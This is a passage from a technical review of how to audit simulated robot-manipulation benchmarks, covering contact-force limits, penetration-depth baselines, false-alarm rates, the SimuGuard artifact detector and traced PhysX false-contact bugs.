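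Solver noise can also determine whether a nearly still object breaks. If two fingers press on a wineglass with 10 N each, the total is 20 N. The whole 20 N counts as impact and the glass breaks if its tiny residual acceleration points along the squeeze, but if the acceleration is at right angles, the weighted load is 10 N and the glass doesn't break.

Balaji and colleagues used the model to test NVIDIA's GR00T, a policy that takes camera images and written instructions. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of episodes, but without damage in only 8%. Because the formula is sensitive to short spikes, these figures can't be used to distinguish rough handling from solver error.

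A hardware test gives the approach some support. When Balaji and colleagues removed damaging episodes from a policy's training data, its rate of unsafe behaviour on a real arm fell from 75% to 15%, with 20 trials per policy. Unsafe behaviour meant visible accidents, such as toppled objects or water on a laptop, so the test doesn't validate the force thresholds.

### Limits for contact with people

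The best-known force limits in robotics protect workers who share a workspace with robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets these limits by body region. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 includes them unchanged in Annex M.

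The force limits for human contact derive partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits therefore describe the onset of pain, not injury. They are based on an assumed contact area of at most 1 cm², and pressure has separate limits. Rigid-body simulators usually report contact points without areas, so an auditor can't check pressure from the contact record alone.

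The specification distinguishes sustained contact from transient contact, which lasts less than 0.5 s and has limits at least twice as high. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how to interpret the specification, points out that some of the specification's definitions depend on whether the body part can recoil and others on how long the force lasts. A brief blow to a trapped hand could therefore fall under either limit.

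Simulated forces are a poor basis for checking these limits if the simulated person is rigid. The specification treats body tissue as a spring of stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the highest safe impact speed as

v_max = F_max × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H) / √k,

where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a forearm, the specification gives a force limit of 160 N, a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a mass of 2 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg could then hit it at 0.62 m/s without exceeding the sustained limit. In a simulator with a rigid forearm, stopping the same relative motion in one 2 ms step takes an average force of 516 N, over three times the limit. The auditor should therefore check speed and effective mass against the formula instead of reading off the contact force.

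ISO (2016) states that its specification applies only to industrial robots, although the principles can be useful for other robots. A household benchmark has nonetheless used the specification's numbers.

### SafeVLA-Bench: a 200 N ceiling on 22,500 rollouts

SafeVLA-Bench scores rollouts from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a newer version of RoboCasa, without changing their tasks or success checks. Fan and colleagues tested 24 vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into robot actions, as GR00T does. Three policies ran on both benchmarks, making 27 policy–benchmark entries. Each LIBERO entry has 800 rollouts, and each RoboCasa-365 entry has 900.

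The benchmark has eight safety rules, of which each task uses those that make sense for it:

- Contact force stays below 200 N. Three rules apply this ceiling to the arm against furniture, the held object against furniture, and any pair of bodies.
- No other object moves more than 5 mm.
- A held object tilts less than 15 degrees in transport and slips less than 2 cm.
- Joint torque stays below 87 N·m, and the arm does not hit itself.

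A rollout is unsafe if it breaks any applicable rule. To record how badly, Fan and colleagues compute a Violation Severity Index. For a measured value s, a limit s_lim and a "severe" value s_sev, the severity is

d = min(1, max(0, s − s_lim) / (s_sev − s_lim)).

For force, the severe value is 400 N, so 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1. A self-collision always scores 1. Each rollout gets the score of its worst violation, and the index is the average of these scores over all rollouts, with safe ones counted as zero.

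Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18 to 28% of their rollouts were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful policy there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of rollouts but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Ranking the policies by severity changes the order again. π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365, at 12.3% of its rollouts, but the worst severity index, at 0.318.

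These figures include violations other than excessive force. At least one contact exceeded 200 N in 12% of LIBERO rollouts and 40% of RoboCasa-365 rollouts. Many other violations involved tilted or displaced objects, which accounted for most of the unsafe successes in one LIBERO suite.

The choice of 200 N has a large effect on the results. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with other ceilings:

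| Force ceiling | Unsafe share of LIBERO successes | Unsafe share of RoboCasa-365 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

They took the 200 N figure from the body-region limits in ISO/TS 15066 and describe it as a simulator proxy, not a certified limit. But these scenes contain no people, and the pressure that hurts a person has no particular relation to the strength of a cabinet or a cup. A wineglass could break well below 200 N, while a sturdy table would survive much more. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 30 N in their CompliantVLA-adaptor experiments on contact-rich tasks from LIBERO and ManiSkill.

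The severe value of 400 N also conflicts with the specification it came from. Fan and colleagues chose it by applying the specification's factor of two for transient contact. In the specification, that factor raises the force allowed in a brief contact, but in the benchmark it sets the force that receives the worst possible score. Most of the violations were brief. In the median LIBERO rollout that broke the force rule, the longest stretch above 200 N was a single 50 ms control step, and on RoboCasa-365 it was four steps. If the 200 N ceiling represented contact with a person who can recoil, many of these contacts would be allowed up to 400 N.

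Fan and colleagues report that policy rankings are fairly stable under moderate changes to the limits, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order). The rankings are more sensitive to the force limit. Halving it reduced the correlation for safety rates to 0.55, and raising it to 500 N changed which policy ranked safest in all five task suites. Requiring a force to stay above 200 N for at least two control steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Evaluations that rank policies by force violations should therefore include results for several force limits and minimum durations.

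In the hardware test, which used a low-cost arm without calibrated force sensing, 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe because the object slipped or fell before its intended release. This confirms that unsafe successes occur outside simulation, but the test did not check any of the force ceilings or establish whether the simulated forces are realistic.

### What a force above or below a limit can mean

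A force above the limit can come from a rough policy or from the simulator. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the contact peaks in their data are partly artifacts of the physics engine. In 12 LIBERO rollouts, all from the same starting state, the contact force was already above 200 N in the first recorded frame. The same violation occurred with different policies, so the fault is in the scene.

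Recorded joint torque stayed at or below 87 N·m in every rollout, although contact force exceeded 200 N in thousands of them. The motors were therefore probably not sustaining most of these forces. The forces could have come from collisions, since a moving arm can deliver a large force without much motor torque, or from solver spikes or contacts between two objects.

Comparing a spike's impulse with the momentum of the colliding bodies can help show whether a real collision could have caused it. A force of 500 N over one 2 ms step delivers an impulse of 1 N·s. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 0.25 m/s has that much momentum, so a policy that drives the arm into an object could produce the spike. A free 100 g can moving at the same speed has only 0.025 N·s. If the 1 N·s impulse appears between that can and a fixed shelf, with nothing else touching the can, no real collision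 at that speed could account for it.

A rollout can also stay below every limit and still be physically wrong. PhysX throws RoboTwin's 10 g can out of its basket with roughly 13 N, which is below the 200 N ceiling, the 30 N threshold and even OopsieVerse's limit for a wineglass. Force limits can also miss false holding. A mug caught on fingers that have sunk into its wall may need only 3 N of support, equal to its weight, which is within both the gripper's rating and the mug's strength.

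## How much overlap and force noise a healthy rollout contains

Even a competent policy on a sound benchmark produces force spikes, overlaps of a few millimetres and contact forces that no real sensor would register. An auditor has to know how large these usually are in a particular simulator before calling a reading abnormal. The auditor can't work this out from material and sensor limits, which describe real objects.

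### Landings, grasps and sustained loads

Landings often produce large force spikes. A 500 g can that falls 5 cm reaches the table at about 1 m/s. If the engine stops it within one 4 ms step, the average force over that step is about 125 N, or 25 times the can's weight. A closing finger has a similar effect and may also end the step slightly inside the object.

Many of the events SimuGuard first flags are ordinary falls. The detector looks for objects that speed up suddenly at a contact, then discards the events that gravity can explain. On a RoboTwin task in which the robot drops bottles into a dustbin, Zhou and colleagues found 20 sudden speed-ups in ten episodes, all of them ordinary drops. In RoboCasa, gravity explained 17 of 22 events. When people labelled 60 episodes from six other RoboTwin tasks, the detector agreed with them on 39 episodes without the gravity check and on 58 with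 it.

Sustained loads add overlap too, so an object overlaps more with a gripper holding it firmly than with a table it rests on. MuJoCo's contacts also yield slightly along the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing simulated four-legged robot sideways and found that, with this kind of compliance, the contacts oscillated sideways. A held object may therefore tremble a little in MuJoCo even if the grasp is good.

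Some noise comes from the geometry rather than the solver. Beker and colleagues describe a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. Sharp mesh edges are particularly difficult, so readings there are likely to be noisier than on flat faces.

### Redundant contacts and unequal masses

The bottom corners of a cube can share friction in many ways, just as they can share its weight. Le Lidec and colleagues tested how different solvers divide the friction. They rewrote the main contact-solving algorithms in one program, so that any differences came from the algorithms rather than the rest of the engine. They then dragged a cube in a straight line with a steadily rising force and recorded the friction at each of its four bottom corners.

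Nothing pulled the cube sideways, so its corners needed no sideways friction. Some solvers still returned sideways forces until the cube began to slide, after about 0.25 s. These forces cancelled, so they did not affect the motion, but they pulled the corners in opposite directions as if to stretch the cube. Le Lidec and colleagues call them jamming internal forces. They appeared with solvers that correct one contact at a time, such as projected Gauss–Seidel and the method used by RaiSim, a simulator for legged robots. Two methods that treat all the contacts together avoided them.

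A per-contact solver adjusts each force using its current estimates of the others. Once the total force holds the cube still, the solver has no error left to correct, so any opposing forces that built up during solving remain. More iterations may not remove them, since they remained in tests that allowed up to 10,000. When the cube started to slide, these opposing forces disappeared with projected Gauss–Seidel but persisted with RaiSim's method.

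This matters for grasping because Bullet, ODE and PhysX all use per-contact solvers, and a grasp has many lasting contacts that are close to slipping. Adding up the forces between the cube and the floor cancels the jamming forces in the total. In a grasp, each finger forms its own contact pair with the object, so opposing forces on two fingers would stay in the record and look like a tighter squeeze. An unexpectedly high but steady grip force can therefore be solver noise.

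Very unequal masses can also keep a solver from converging. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. The per-contact solvers reached their iteration limit without converging and produced unrealistic motion. The methods that treat contacts together handled the stack, and accuracy improved as the masses became more similar. A mass ratio of a million is far beyond any household task, but benchmarks also run the solver for far less time. RoboTwin, for example, uses 10 position iterations, and its robot handles a 10 g can.

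Some extra overlap is normal when an arm presses a light object against a table. In extreme cases, the overlap becomes an artifact, as in a PhysX test where a heavy cube ejected a light one at 63 m/s. The cubes really did overlap, and Zhou and colleagues got the same result after fixing the collision-detection error that sent RoboTwin's cans flying.

### Scenes that start in overlap

The 650 LIBERO starting states with objects inside the floor or a table come from all ten tasks in the LIBERO-Object suite and three tasks in LIBERO-10. In one scene, the salad dressing starts 37.7 mm deep in the floor, the milk 34.8 mm and the alphabet soup 23.6 mm. All three leave the floor in the first 10 ms, at speeds between 0.86 and 1.38 m/s. They land by 0.3 s and are lying still when the policy takes over at 0.75 s.

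The policy succeeded about as often from the overlapping starting states (130 episodes) as from the others (270). The comparison isn't controlled, because the overlapping starts belong to particular tasks, which may be easier than the rest. The timing is better evidence that the overlap does little harm.

These states could still ruin a baseline if recording began at reset. The stored states of a scene differ only in the horizontal positions of the objects, so they all have the same depth. Every episode in the salad dressing scene would therefore have a maximum depth of at least 37.7 mm, and a threshold based on those maxima would miss a 20 mm overlap later in an episode. The auditor should save the settling period separately and start the baseline when the policy starts controlling the robot.

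### Why published depths cannot be pooled

The best-known figure in the literature for normal penetration depth is 2 mm, a convention from work on reference poses, but real human grasps exceed it. *GRAB* (2020), a motion-capture dataset of people handling objects, reports an average penetration of 3.25 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.68 mm, when people used the objects. It attributes the overlap to soft tissue, which compresses in a real hand but not in the digital model. Nearly all of these real grasps would fail a 2 mm limit, while 99.9% would pass a 5.8 mm limit.

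That doesn't make 5.8 mm a good limit for a robot, because a rigid metal finger has no soft tissue and the GRAB poses didn't come from a physics engine. The statistic may also differ from the maximum depth that an audit would record. GRAB plots the maximum, mean and median depth over the hand's vertices in each frame and calls 3.25 mm the mean, but Abuelsamen considers the definition of that number unclear. If it is an average over vertices, the maximum is higher.

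*ContactPose* (2020), another dataset of captured grasps, reports a mean penetration depth of 2.02 mm and a median of 1.53 mm. It lists 11.0 mm for an older dataset, but notes that this figure measures how far the hand's joints lie inside the object, while its own figures measure how far the hand's surface does.

Depth has competing definitions, even for the same pair of meshes. *Hand-Object Contact Consistency Reasoning for Human Grasps Generation* (2021) uses the largest distance from a penetrating hand vertex to the object's surface. *3D Whole-body Grasp Synthesis with Directional Controllability* (2024) uses the shortest distance the hand would have to move, opposite to the direction the palm faces, to clear all overlap. Suppose the fingers reach 40 mm along the sides of a box and sink 1 mm into them. The depth is 1 mm by the first definition but 40 mm by the second, because the hand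 has to move back until the fingertips pass the edge of the box.

The two papers also measure overlap volume at different resolutions. Each counts the small cubes that lie inside both the hand and the object, but the cubes are 5 mm wide (125 mm³ each) in the 2021 paper and 1 mm wide (1 mm³ each) in the 2024 paper.

Average penetration depth also depends on which objects and grasps are included. *Human Universal Grasping* (2026) points out that a correct human grasp of a pillow lies almost entirely inside the pillow's rigid mesh. The paper averages depth only over grasps that intersect the object and separately reports how often grasps intersect. A paper that counted non-intersecting grasps as zero would report a lower average for the same grasps.

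### Building a baseline for one benchmark

Since no published penetration depth applies generally, the auditor has to measure what is normal for the benchmark being audited. No source describes a complete standard procedure, but the following steps cover the causes of noise above.

1. Leave each object on its support for a few seconds without the robot. Check that the contact force equals the object's weight, and record the resting depth and any fluctuation.
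2. Run a scripted controller, or use policy rollouts that someone has watched and judged sound.
3. Group the contacts by type of pair, such as fingertip and object or object and container, and by approach speed. A learned policy that closes its fingers twice as fast as the script will produce larger spikes even if nothing is wrong.
4. For each group, record the largest depth and the largest impulse in each episode.
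5. Set a threshold near the top of these per-episode maxima.
6. Repeat the runs with half the physics step, keeping the duration of each action the same.

For step 5, suppose there are n healthy episodes and the auditor sets the threshold at the k-th largest of their maxima. If the policy's healthy episodes resemble those in the baseline, the chance that a new one exceeds the threshold is on average

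k / (n + 1).

With 199 episodes and the second-largest episode maximum as the threshold, the false alarm rate is 2/200, or 1%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, including the long tail that contact forces often have.

Step 6 helps explain where a reading comes from, because different effects respond differently to the step length:

| Reading | Expected change at half the step |
|---|---|
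| Overlap left by a fast approach | About half |
| Resting depth in MuJoCo with the same time constant | None |
| Average force when a body stops in one step | About double |
| Impulse of the same impact | None |
| Speed needed to remove a given overlap in one step | Double |
| Overlap in a stored starting state | None |
| Depth of a false contact in PhysX | None, if it recurs |

The dragged cube experiment provides some evidence for this test. MuJoCo and Drake use a simplified friction model that makes a sliding object float slightly above the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues compared a solver of this type with an accurate reference run at a time step of 0.01 ms, and found that the error in the cube's path was proportional to the time step. A reading that shrinks in proportion to the time step is probably numerical error.

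A reading that stays the same when the time step changes could be a harmless resting depth or a false contact, so the auditor still has to compare it with the resting test. Changing the time step also alters the timing of every contact, which may make an episode unfold differently. Comparing the distribution of maxima over many episodes is therefore safer than comparing individual episodes.

### How false alarms add up

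A threshold that seems strict can produce mostly false alarms when an audit applies it many times. The replayed RoboTwin episodes average about 25,000 physics steps, so if 99.9% of healthy steps stay below a limit, a typical episode still triggers about 25 alarms. Checking only the maximum in each episode avoids this, but checking many contact pairs causes the same problem.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 types of contact pair, and the auditor gives each a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate. If the pairs are independent, the chance that a healthy episode triggers at least one alarm is

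1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

In 500 episodes, of which five contain a real artifact, the audit would flag about 90 healthy episodes as well as the five real ones. About 95% of the flags would be false. (Contact pairs in the same scene are usually related, so the true rate would lie somewhere between 1% and 18%.)

The auditor could lower the false alarm rate for each pair to 0.05%, which keeps the overall rate at about 1%. But by the formula above, this takes at least 1,999 healthy episodes. The auditor can use fewer episodes by giving each one a single score. To compute it, the auditor divides each pair's maximum by the typical maximum for that pair, measured in a separate set of healthy runs, and keeps the largest ratio. A threshold on this score needs only 99 further healthy episodes for a 1% false alarm rate. In the example, it would flag about five healthy episodes instead of 90. However, a pair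 with unusually variable readings can dominate the score and hide smaller anomalies in other pairs.

### How many flags are real

Zhou and colleagues measured SimuGuard's precision, the share of its flags that are real artifacts, by having people watch the flagged motion. The table lists the main kinds of flag they checked.

| Benchmark and kind of flag | Judged real |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin, can placed in basket | 37 of 40 |
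| RoboLab, contact with a robot link | 12 of 21 |
| RoboLab, one object against another | 11 of 36 |
| RoboLab, fruit that starts inside its plate | 1 of 24 |
| RoboLab, shelf rack sliding on the table | 0 of 15 |
| RoboDojo, contact at least 3 mm deep | 24 of 38 |
| RoboDojo, contact shallower than 3 mm | 8 of 62 |

Five robotics engineers rated the RoboTwin clips without knowing which the detector had flagged. They also judged 20 clips chosen to look suspicious and found none physically implausible. One member of the research team did all the checking for RoboLab and RoboDojo, so those figures are less certain.

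After adjusting for how common each kind of flag was, precision was 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo, against 92.5% on RoboTwin's can task. The detector used the same thresholds throughout, and much of the difference probably comes from how common artifacts are. In the can task, 37 of 90 episodes contained a flagged artifact, whereas real artifacts occurred in only about 5% of RoboLab episodes, judging by the figures for that benchmark. Precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

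A stricter depth rule improves precision but misses some artifacts. On RoboDojo, keeping only flags at least 3 mm deep raises precision from 30% to 65% and retains 71% of the real artifacts the detector had flagged. SimuGuard flagged 416 of the 2,880 episodes, so these percentages imply that a reviewer would watch about 135 episodes instead of 416 but miss roughly 36 real artifacts. That loss may be acceptable for a first survey of a benchmark, but not for a corrected success rate, because shallow artifacts can also determine whether an episode succeeds.

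Depth is also a poor detector by itself. On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues compared SimuGuard with simpler rules, set so that each flagged 15.9% of episodes:

| Rule | Flags that were real | Real artifacts found |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest jump in velocity | 19% | 62% |
| Largest penetration depth | 13% | 34% |

A speed rule scored slightly higher than SimuGuard on a combined measure of precision and coverage, 41 against 39, but it was tuned on the reviewed episodes, using the same labels that were used to judge it. The depth rule scored no higher than 22 under any tuning. These results concern implausible motion, but depth may be more useful for finding false holding, where little moves.

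The reviewer also watched 200 unflagged episodes from RoboLab and RoboDojo and found one missed artifact, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. This suggests that the detector misses few visible errors. It is weaker evidence on whether the detector misses overlap that only steadies a closed grip, since such a grasp can look normal on video.

The number of flags depends heavily on the thresholds. Zhou and colleagues tried 26 combinations on the RoboLab recordings, and the share of flagged episodes for the policy π0.5 ranged from 9.6 to 26.7%. Its success rate after excluding those episodes varied only from 29.0 to 30.6%. But treating every flag as real biases the result. With the original thresholds, excluding all flagged episodes raises the success rate from 28.1 to 29.9%, while a correction based on the human review gives 28.5%.

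### When the baseline is faulty

A scripted controller doesn't guarantee a healthy baseline, because the simulator can launch an object even when the robot places it well. Zhou and colleagues ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration of the can task with 60 random seeds, and 18 episodes contained an artifact. If an auditor used those runs as a baseline, the artifacts would determine the 99th percentile, and the auditor would treat similar events in a policy's rollouts as normal.

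Keeping only the successful demonstrations would leave some artifacts in the data. The demonstration succeeded on 51 of the 60 seeds, so at least nine of the episodes with an artifact must have passed. The auditor should plot the maxima before choosing a threshold, because ordinary and false contacts may form separate clusters, in this case around a few millimetres and around 20 mm.

A related task can provide another check. When LingBot-VA placed cans in a plastic box in 40 RoboTwin episodes, SimuGuard flagged no artifacts. If the same kind of object overlaps deeply with one container but not another, the container's collision geometry needs inspection before anyone uses either task as a baseline.

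A reviewer also has to watch the scripted runs with the highest readings. The reviewer should exclude an episode only because of how the object moved or because the recorded shapes did not really overlap. Excluding the deepest episodes for their depth alone would lower the threshold until ordinary landings and firm grasps triggered it.

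## Patterns that show force is coming from overlap

A depth or force above the healthy baseline flags an episode for review but doesn't identify the cause. The auditor can often find the cause in the log, because force that comes from overlap leaves recognisable patterns. Six patterns are worth checking, and each also has harmless causes that the auditor has to rule out.

### Depth that grows faster than the bodies approach

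Rigid bodies can only sink further into each other by moving. Let d be the signed gap between two convex pieces, negative when they overlap. Over one physics step of length Δt,

d_after ≥ d_before − uΔt,

where u is the highest closing speed between the two pieces. The log gives an upper limit for it:

u ≤ |v₁ − v₂| + ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the velocities of the two centres of mass, ω₁ and ω₂ are the rotation speeds in radians per second, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each centre to the farthest point of its body. If the reported gap shrinks by more than uΔt, the bodies' motion can't have produced the overlap.

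The RoboTwin can that left its basket at 22 m/s fails this test. It was drifting at 0.2 m/s, or 0.8 mm per step, but the pieces would have had to close at about 12 m/s to go from a 21 mm gap to the reported 27.5 mm overlap in one step.

Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this test on 832 flagged events in RoboLab, with a tolerance of 2 mm. In 609 events the depth was below 3 mm, too shallow for the test to be very informative. The depth fitted the motion in 163 events and did not in the other 60. In one of those 60, a dressing bottle moved 0.1 mm while its reported overlap with a finger reached 30 mm, then moved away at 2.64 m/s. The 60 events came from 57 episodes, and in 32 of these the other body was a finger, so false contacts can disturb a grasp as well as a placement.

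A contact that passes the test can still cause an artifact. In another RoboLab event, a spoon moved 17 mm and ended up 5.2 mm inside a plate. The overlap was real in the simulator, but the engine's push to separate the two objects was still an artifact. On RoboDojo, a reviewer judged 15 of 18 flags that failed the test to be real artifacts, compared with 9 of 20 other flags with deep contacts.

The contact normal in the same log provides a second check. It should point from one body toward the other and should not reverse between steps. One step before an ejection, the can was on the correct side of the normal in all 1,958 recorded can–basket contacts. When the ejection began, it was on the wrong side in 34 of the 35 deep contacts.

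A log can also fail the inequality because the recorder paired contacts from the start of a step with poses from the end, or because a benchmark script moved an object between steps without giving it a velocity. Calculating motion from the change in recorded poses, instead of from the velocities, accounts for the scripted move. The overlap in that case is real, but the script caused it, not the policy.

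MuJoCo can report a false depth too. In a LIBERO task where the robot puts a mug in a microwave, it reported a contact between the mug and a plate of the microwave that was 242.8 mm deep, with a force of 412 N. MuJoCo's own distance query gave 1.4 mm for the same pair. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s, and the episode failed.

### Tracing a false contact to its cause

The inequality shows that a reported depth is wrong but not why. For RoboTwin's cans, Zhou and colleagues found the cause by testing smaller and smaller parts of the engine.

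In the recordings of LingBot-VA's can task, 37 episodes had an artifact. In 35 of these, the engine reported an overlap of more than 5 mm when the ejection began. At the start of that step, the pieces involved were a median of 15 mm apart.

They then changed the engine's state just before the ejection. Writing the can's pose back unchanged, which clears PhysX's stored contact data for the can, removed the artifact in 6 of 9 episodes. Reducing the contact offset of the can and basket from 10 mm to 1 mm left an artifact in only 4 of the 37 episodes. Neither change moves the can, so neither should have much effect if the can were really inside the wall.

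Finally, they ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator, using a short program that built the two pieces from their corner points and called the code on the recorded poses. The program reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, 4 from the can task and 16 from a bowl-stacking task. The cause was a fixed threshold that makes PhysX 5.3.1 reject small triangles during its distance search. PhysX 5.4.0 lowered this threshold from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁴⁶. With the lower value, the program returned none of the 20 false contacts and still reported the same depth for four real overlaps. Version 5.4.0 also made one other change to the same routine, but that change alone removed none of the can's false contacts.

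This is strong evidence for the cause, because the program contains no policy, robot or solver. The fix also worked inside the simulator. Changing only that constant reduced the number of RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations with an artifact from 18 of 60 to 1 on the can task, and from 6 of 60 to 0 on the bowl task. An auditor can check for the fault by looking up the PhysX version. SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still include PhysX 5.3.1.

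False contacts can also occur without this threshold. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, where the contact code is different and doesn't use it. In one episode, the engine reported a contact about 13 mm deep between a tube and the top of its rack, and the tube left at 2.6 m/s. When Zhou and colleagues continued from the same saved state with PhysX on the CPU, the tube and rack did not overlap and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. The contact normal was again reversed in the GPU run, and the rack wall was under 5 mm thick. They have not yet found the faulty step in the code.

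### Exit speed close to depth divided by step length

If an engine removes an overlap δ within one time step Δt, the object gains a speed of about δ/Δt. The auditor can therefore divide the depth at the start of an event by Δt and compare the result with the speed the object gained.

| Event | Depth | Step | δ/Δt | Speed gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin can, median of 99 ejections | 21.5 mm | 4 ms | 5.4 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
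| RoboTwin can, traced episode | 27.5 mm | 4 ms | 6.9 m/s | about 22 m/s |
| RoboDojo tube | 10.9 mm | 4 ms | 2.7 m/s | about 4.3 m/s |
| LIBERO salad dressing (MuJoCo) | 37.7 mm | 2 ms | 19 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

In the three PhysX events, the measured speed is 0.8 to 3.2 times the prediction, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The rule fails for the salad dressing because MuJoCo spreads the correction over its time constant.

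An object can leave an overlap faster than the depenetration limit. The RoboDojo tube left its rack at 4.31 m/s with a limit of 3 m/s, at 1.88 m/s with a limit of 1 m/s, and at 0.62 m/s with a limit of 0.3 m/s. If a benchmark sets a limit, exit speeds of up to about twice that value are consistent with force from overlap.

Timing helps distinguish a push caused by overlap from ordinary handling, because a hand that throws an object accelerates it over many steps. In the can task, the can's median speed was 0.15 m/s one step before the ejections. Its largest single-step gain in speed came when the artifact began in 33 of the 37 episodes, and within four steps of that in the others.

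So does the direction of the push. A single contact can only push an object within an angle of arctan μ from the contact normal, where μ is the friction coefficient. For μ = 0.5 that is 27 degrees. If the velocity change, after subtracting gravity, points outside this cone, another contact must have contributed. (False contacts pass this check, because the solver pushes along whatever normal it receives.)

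Comparing an object's speed with δ/Δt, the overlap depth divided by the time step, is misleading when the overlap is shallow. For a 3 mm overlap and a 4 ms step, δ/Δt is 0.75 m/s, which a robot finger can easily impart by hitting the object. A match is evidence of overlap-driven force only if the predicted speed is well above the robot's own speed at the time.

### Momentum that gravity and the robot cannot explain

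A table or basket at rest can stop or redirect an object, but it can't add energy to the object. If an object speeds up at such a contact, the energy has to come from gravity, the robot or something already moving. The traced can, which weighs 10 g, gained 2.4 J within one step while no part of the robot touched it. It would have had to fall about 25 m to gain that much energy from gravity.

SimuGuard's detector is built on this idea. It compares speeds instead of adding up energy, since speeds are easier to read from any engine. An event has to pass every row of this table:

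| Stage | Condition for keeping the event |
|---|---|
| Contact | The object's velocity jumps by 0.35 m/s or more within a single 4 ms step, its speed exceeds 0.5 m/s, and it was in contact with another body no more than 40 ms earlier |
| Confirmation | Within 240 ms it travels at least 4 cm, and it either flies free for at least 16 ms or stays in violent contact with its container |
| Gravity | Its peak speed in the next 0.1 s is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), where Δz is the height it fell before that peak |
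| Carrier | Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of the fastest body that touched both the object and the robot in the previous 40 ms |

Zhou and colleagues treat the first two rows as one stage. The velocity threshold scales with the step length. A change of 0.35 m/s in 4 ms is an acceleration about nine times that of free fall. "Violent" contact means a velocity change of at least 0.75 m/s and a speed of at least 1 m/s.

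The gravity condition allows a wide margin, but only for objects that have fallen. Under this condition, a drop of 6 mm is enough to explain a speed of 0.5 m/s, so the detector discards most ordinary landings and bounces.

The carrier condition covers motion that the robot transmits through another object. If the robot's base pushes a basket across the floor, the bread inside moves at the basket's speed without the robot touching it. The factor of 1.5 is also reasonable for collisions. A heavy body moving at speed V can send a light, stationary object off at up to (1 + e)V, where e is the coefficient of restitution, so 1.5 allows for a fairly bouncy impact (e = 0.5).

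On 200 episodes from eight RoboTwin tasks, the contact and confirmation conditions produced 169 events. The gravity condition reduced these to 22, and the carrier condition to 17. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from the gravity condition, which recognises falls.

A more exact test uses the contact impulses. For each step,

J_rest = m(v⁺ − v⁻) − m g Δt − J_robot,

where v⁻ and v⁺ are the object's velocities before and after the step, and J_robot is the total impulse from the robot's links. What remains, J_rest, came from other bodies. If those bodies are at rest and J_rest speeds the object up, the contact has added energy. This version doesn't need the object to travel 4 cm. SimuGuard would miss an artifact that slides a peg the last 5 mm into its hole, and that is precisely the kind that could make a policy look better.

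When an object moves faster than the robot's fingers for a legitimate physical reason, it has usually been squeezed out. If two fingers close on a slippery wedge whose sides each slope by 15 degrees from the direction of escape, the wedge shoots out at 3.7 times the speed of either finger, as a real bar of soap can. In the log, J_robot then accounts for all of the object's momentum. It also does so when the contact with the robot is false, as with the bottle and the finger in RoboLab. J_robot therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and the auditor has to use the depth inequality.

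### Overlap that holds an object without a matching grip

Ejections are easy to see. False holding is quieter, because the object stays where the policy wants it.

Suppose two fingers press on the sides of an object of mass m, each with normal force N. Friction can carry the weight only if

N ≥ mg / (2μ).

A 300 g mug with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs 2.9 N of normal force per finger to stay up. If the logged force is only 0.5 N per finger and the mug stays up for several seconds, something else supports it. In a tangled grasp, that support would be upward normal force from parts of the hand that lie inside the mug. The auditor can list the contacts that carry the weight and check whether the detailed meshes overlap there. If the normal force at the fingers is large enough to hold the mug but exceeds what the gripper's motor supplies, overlap may be inflating the squeeze instead.

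The best-documented case is Christen and colleagues' comparison of their learned policy with baselines that hold a fixed pose. The baseline in the table first moves the fingers onto the object's surface. "Held" means the object did not fall for five seconds.

| Test object | Baseline held | Baseline overlap | Policy held | Policy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 100% | 13.4 cm³ | 50% | 1.6 cm³ |
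| Mug | 100% | 9.1 cm³ | 83% | 1.3 cm³ |
| Bleach bottle | 80% | 15.4 cm³ | 60% | 2.1 cm³ |
| Pitcher | 50% | 25.5 cm³ | 50% | 3.1 cm³ |
| Wood block | 50% | 11.7 cm³ | 100% | 4.2 cm³ |
| Average of 20 objects | 50% | 9.7 cm³ | 63% | 1.8 cm³ |

Christen and colleagues name the bowl and the bleach bottle as examples of tangling. But the pitcher had the most overlap and fell half the time, so overlap volume alone does not predict whether an object is held. A second baseline, which skipped the step of moving the fingers, had less than half the overlap on average (4.4 cm³) and held only 35% of the objects. This is consistent with overlap helping, although placing the fingers on the surface would also improve a real grip. The rates for individual objects are rough because each seems to come from only a handful of grasps.

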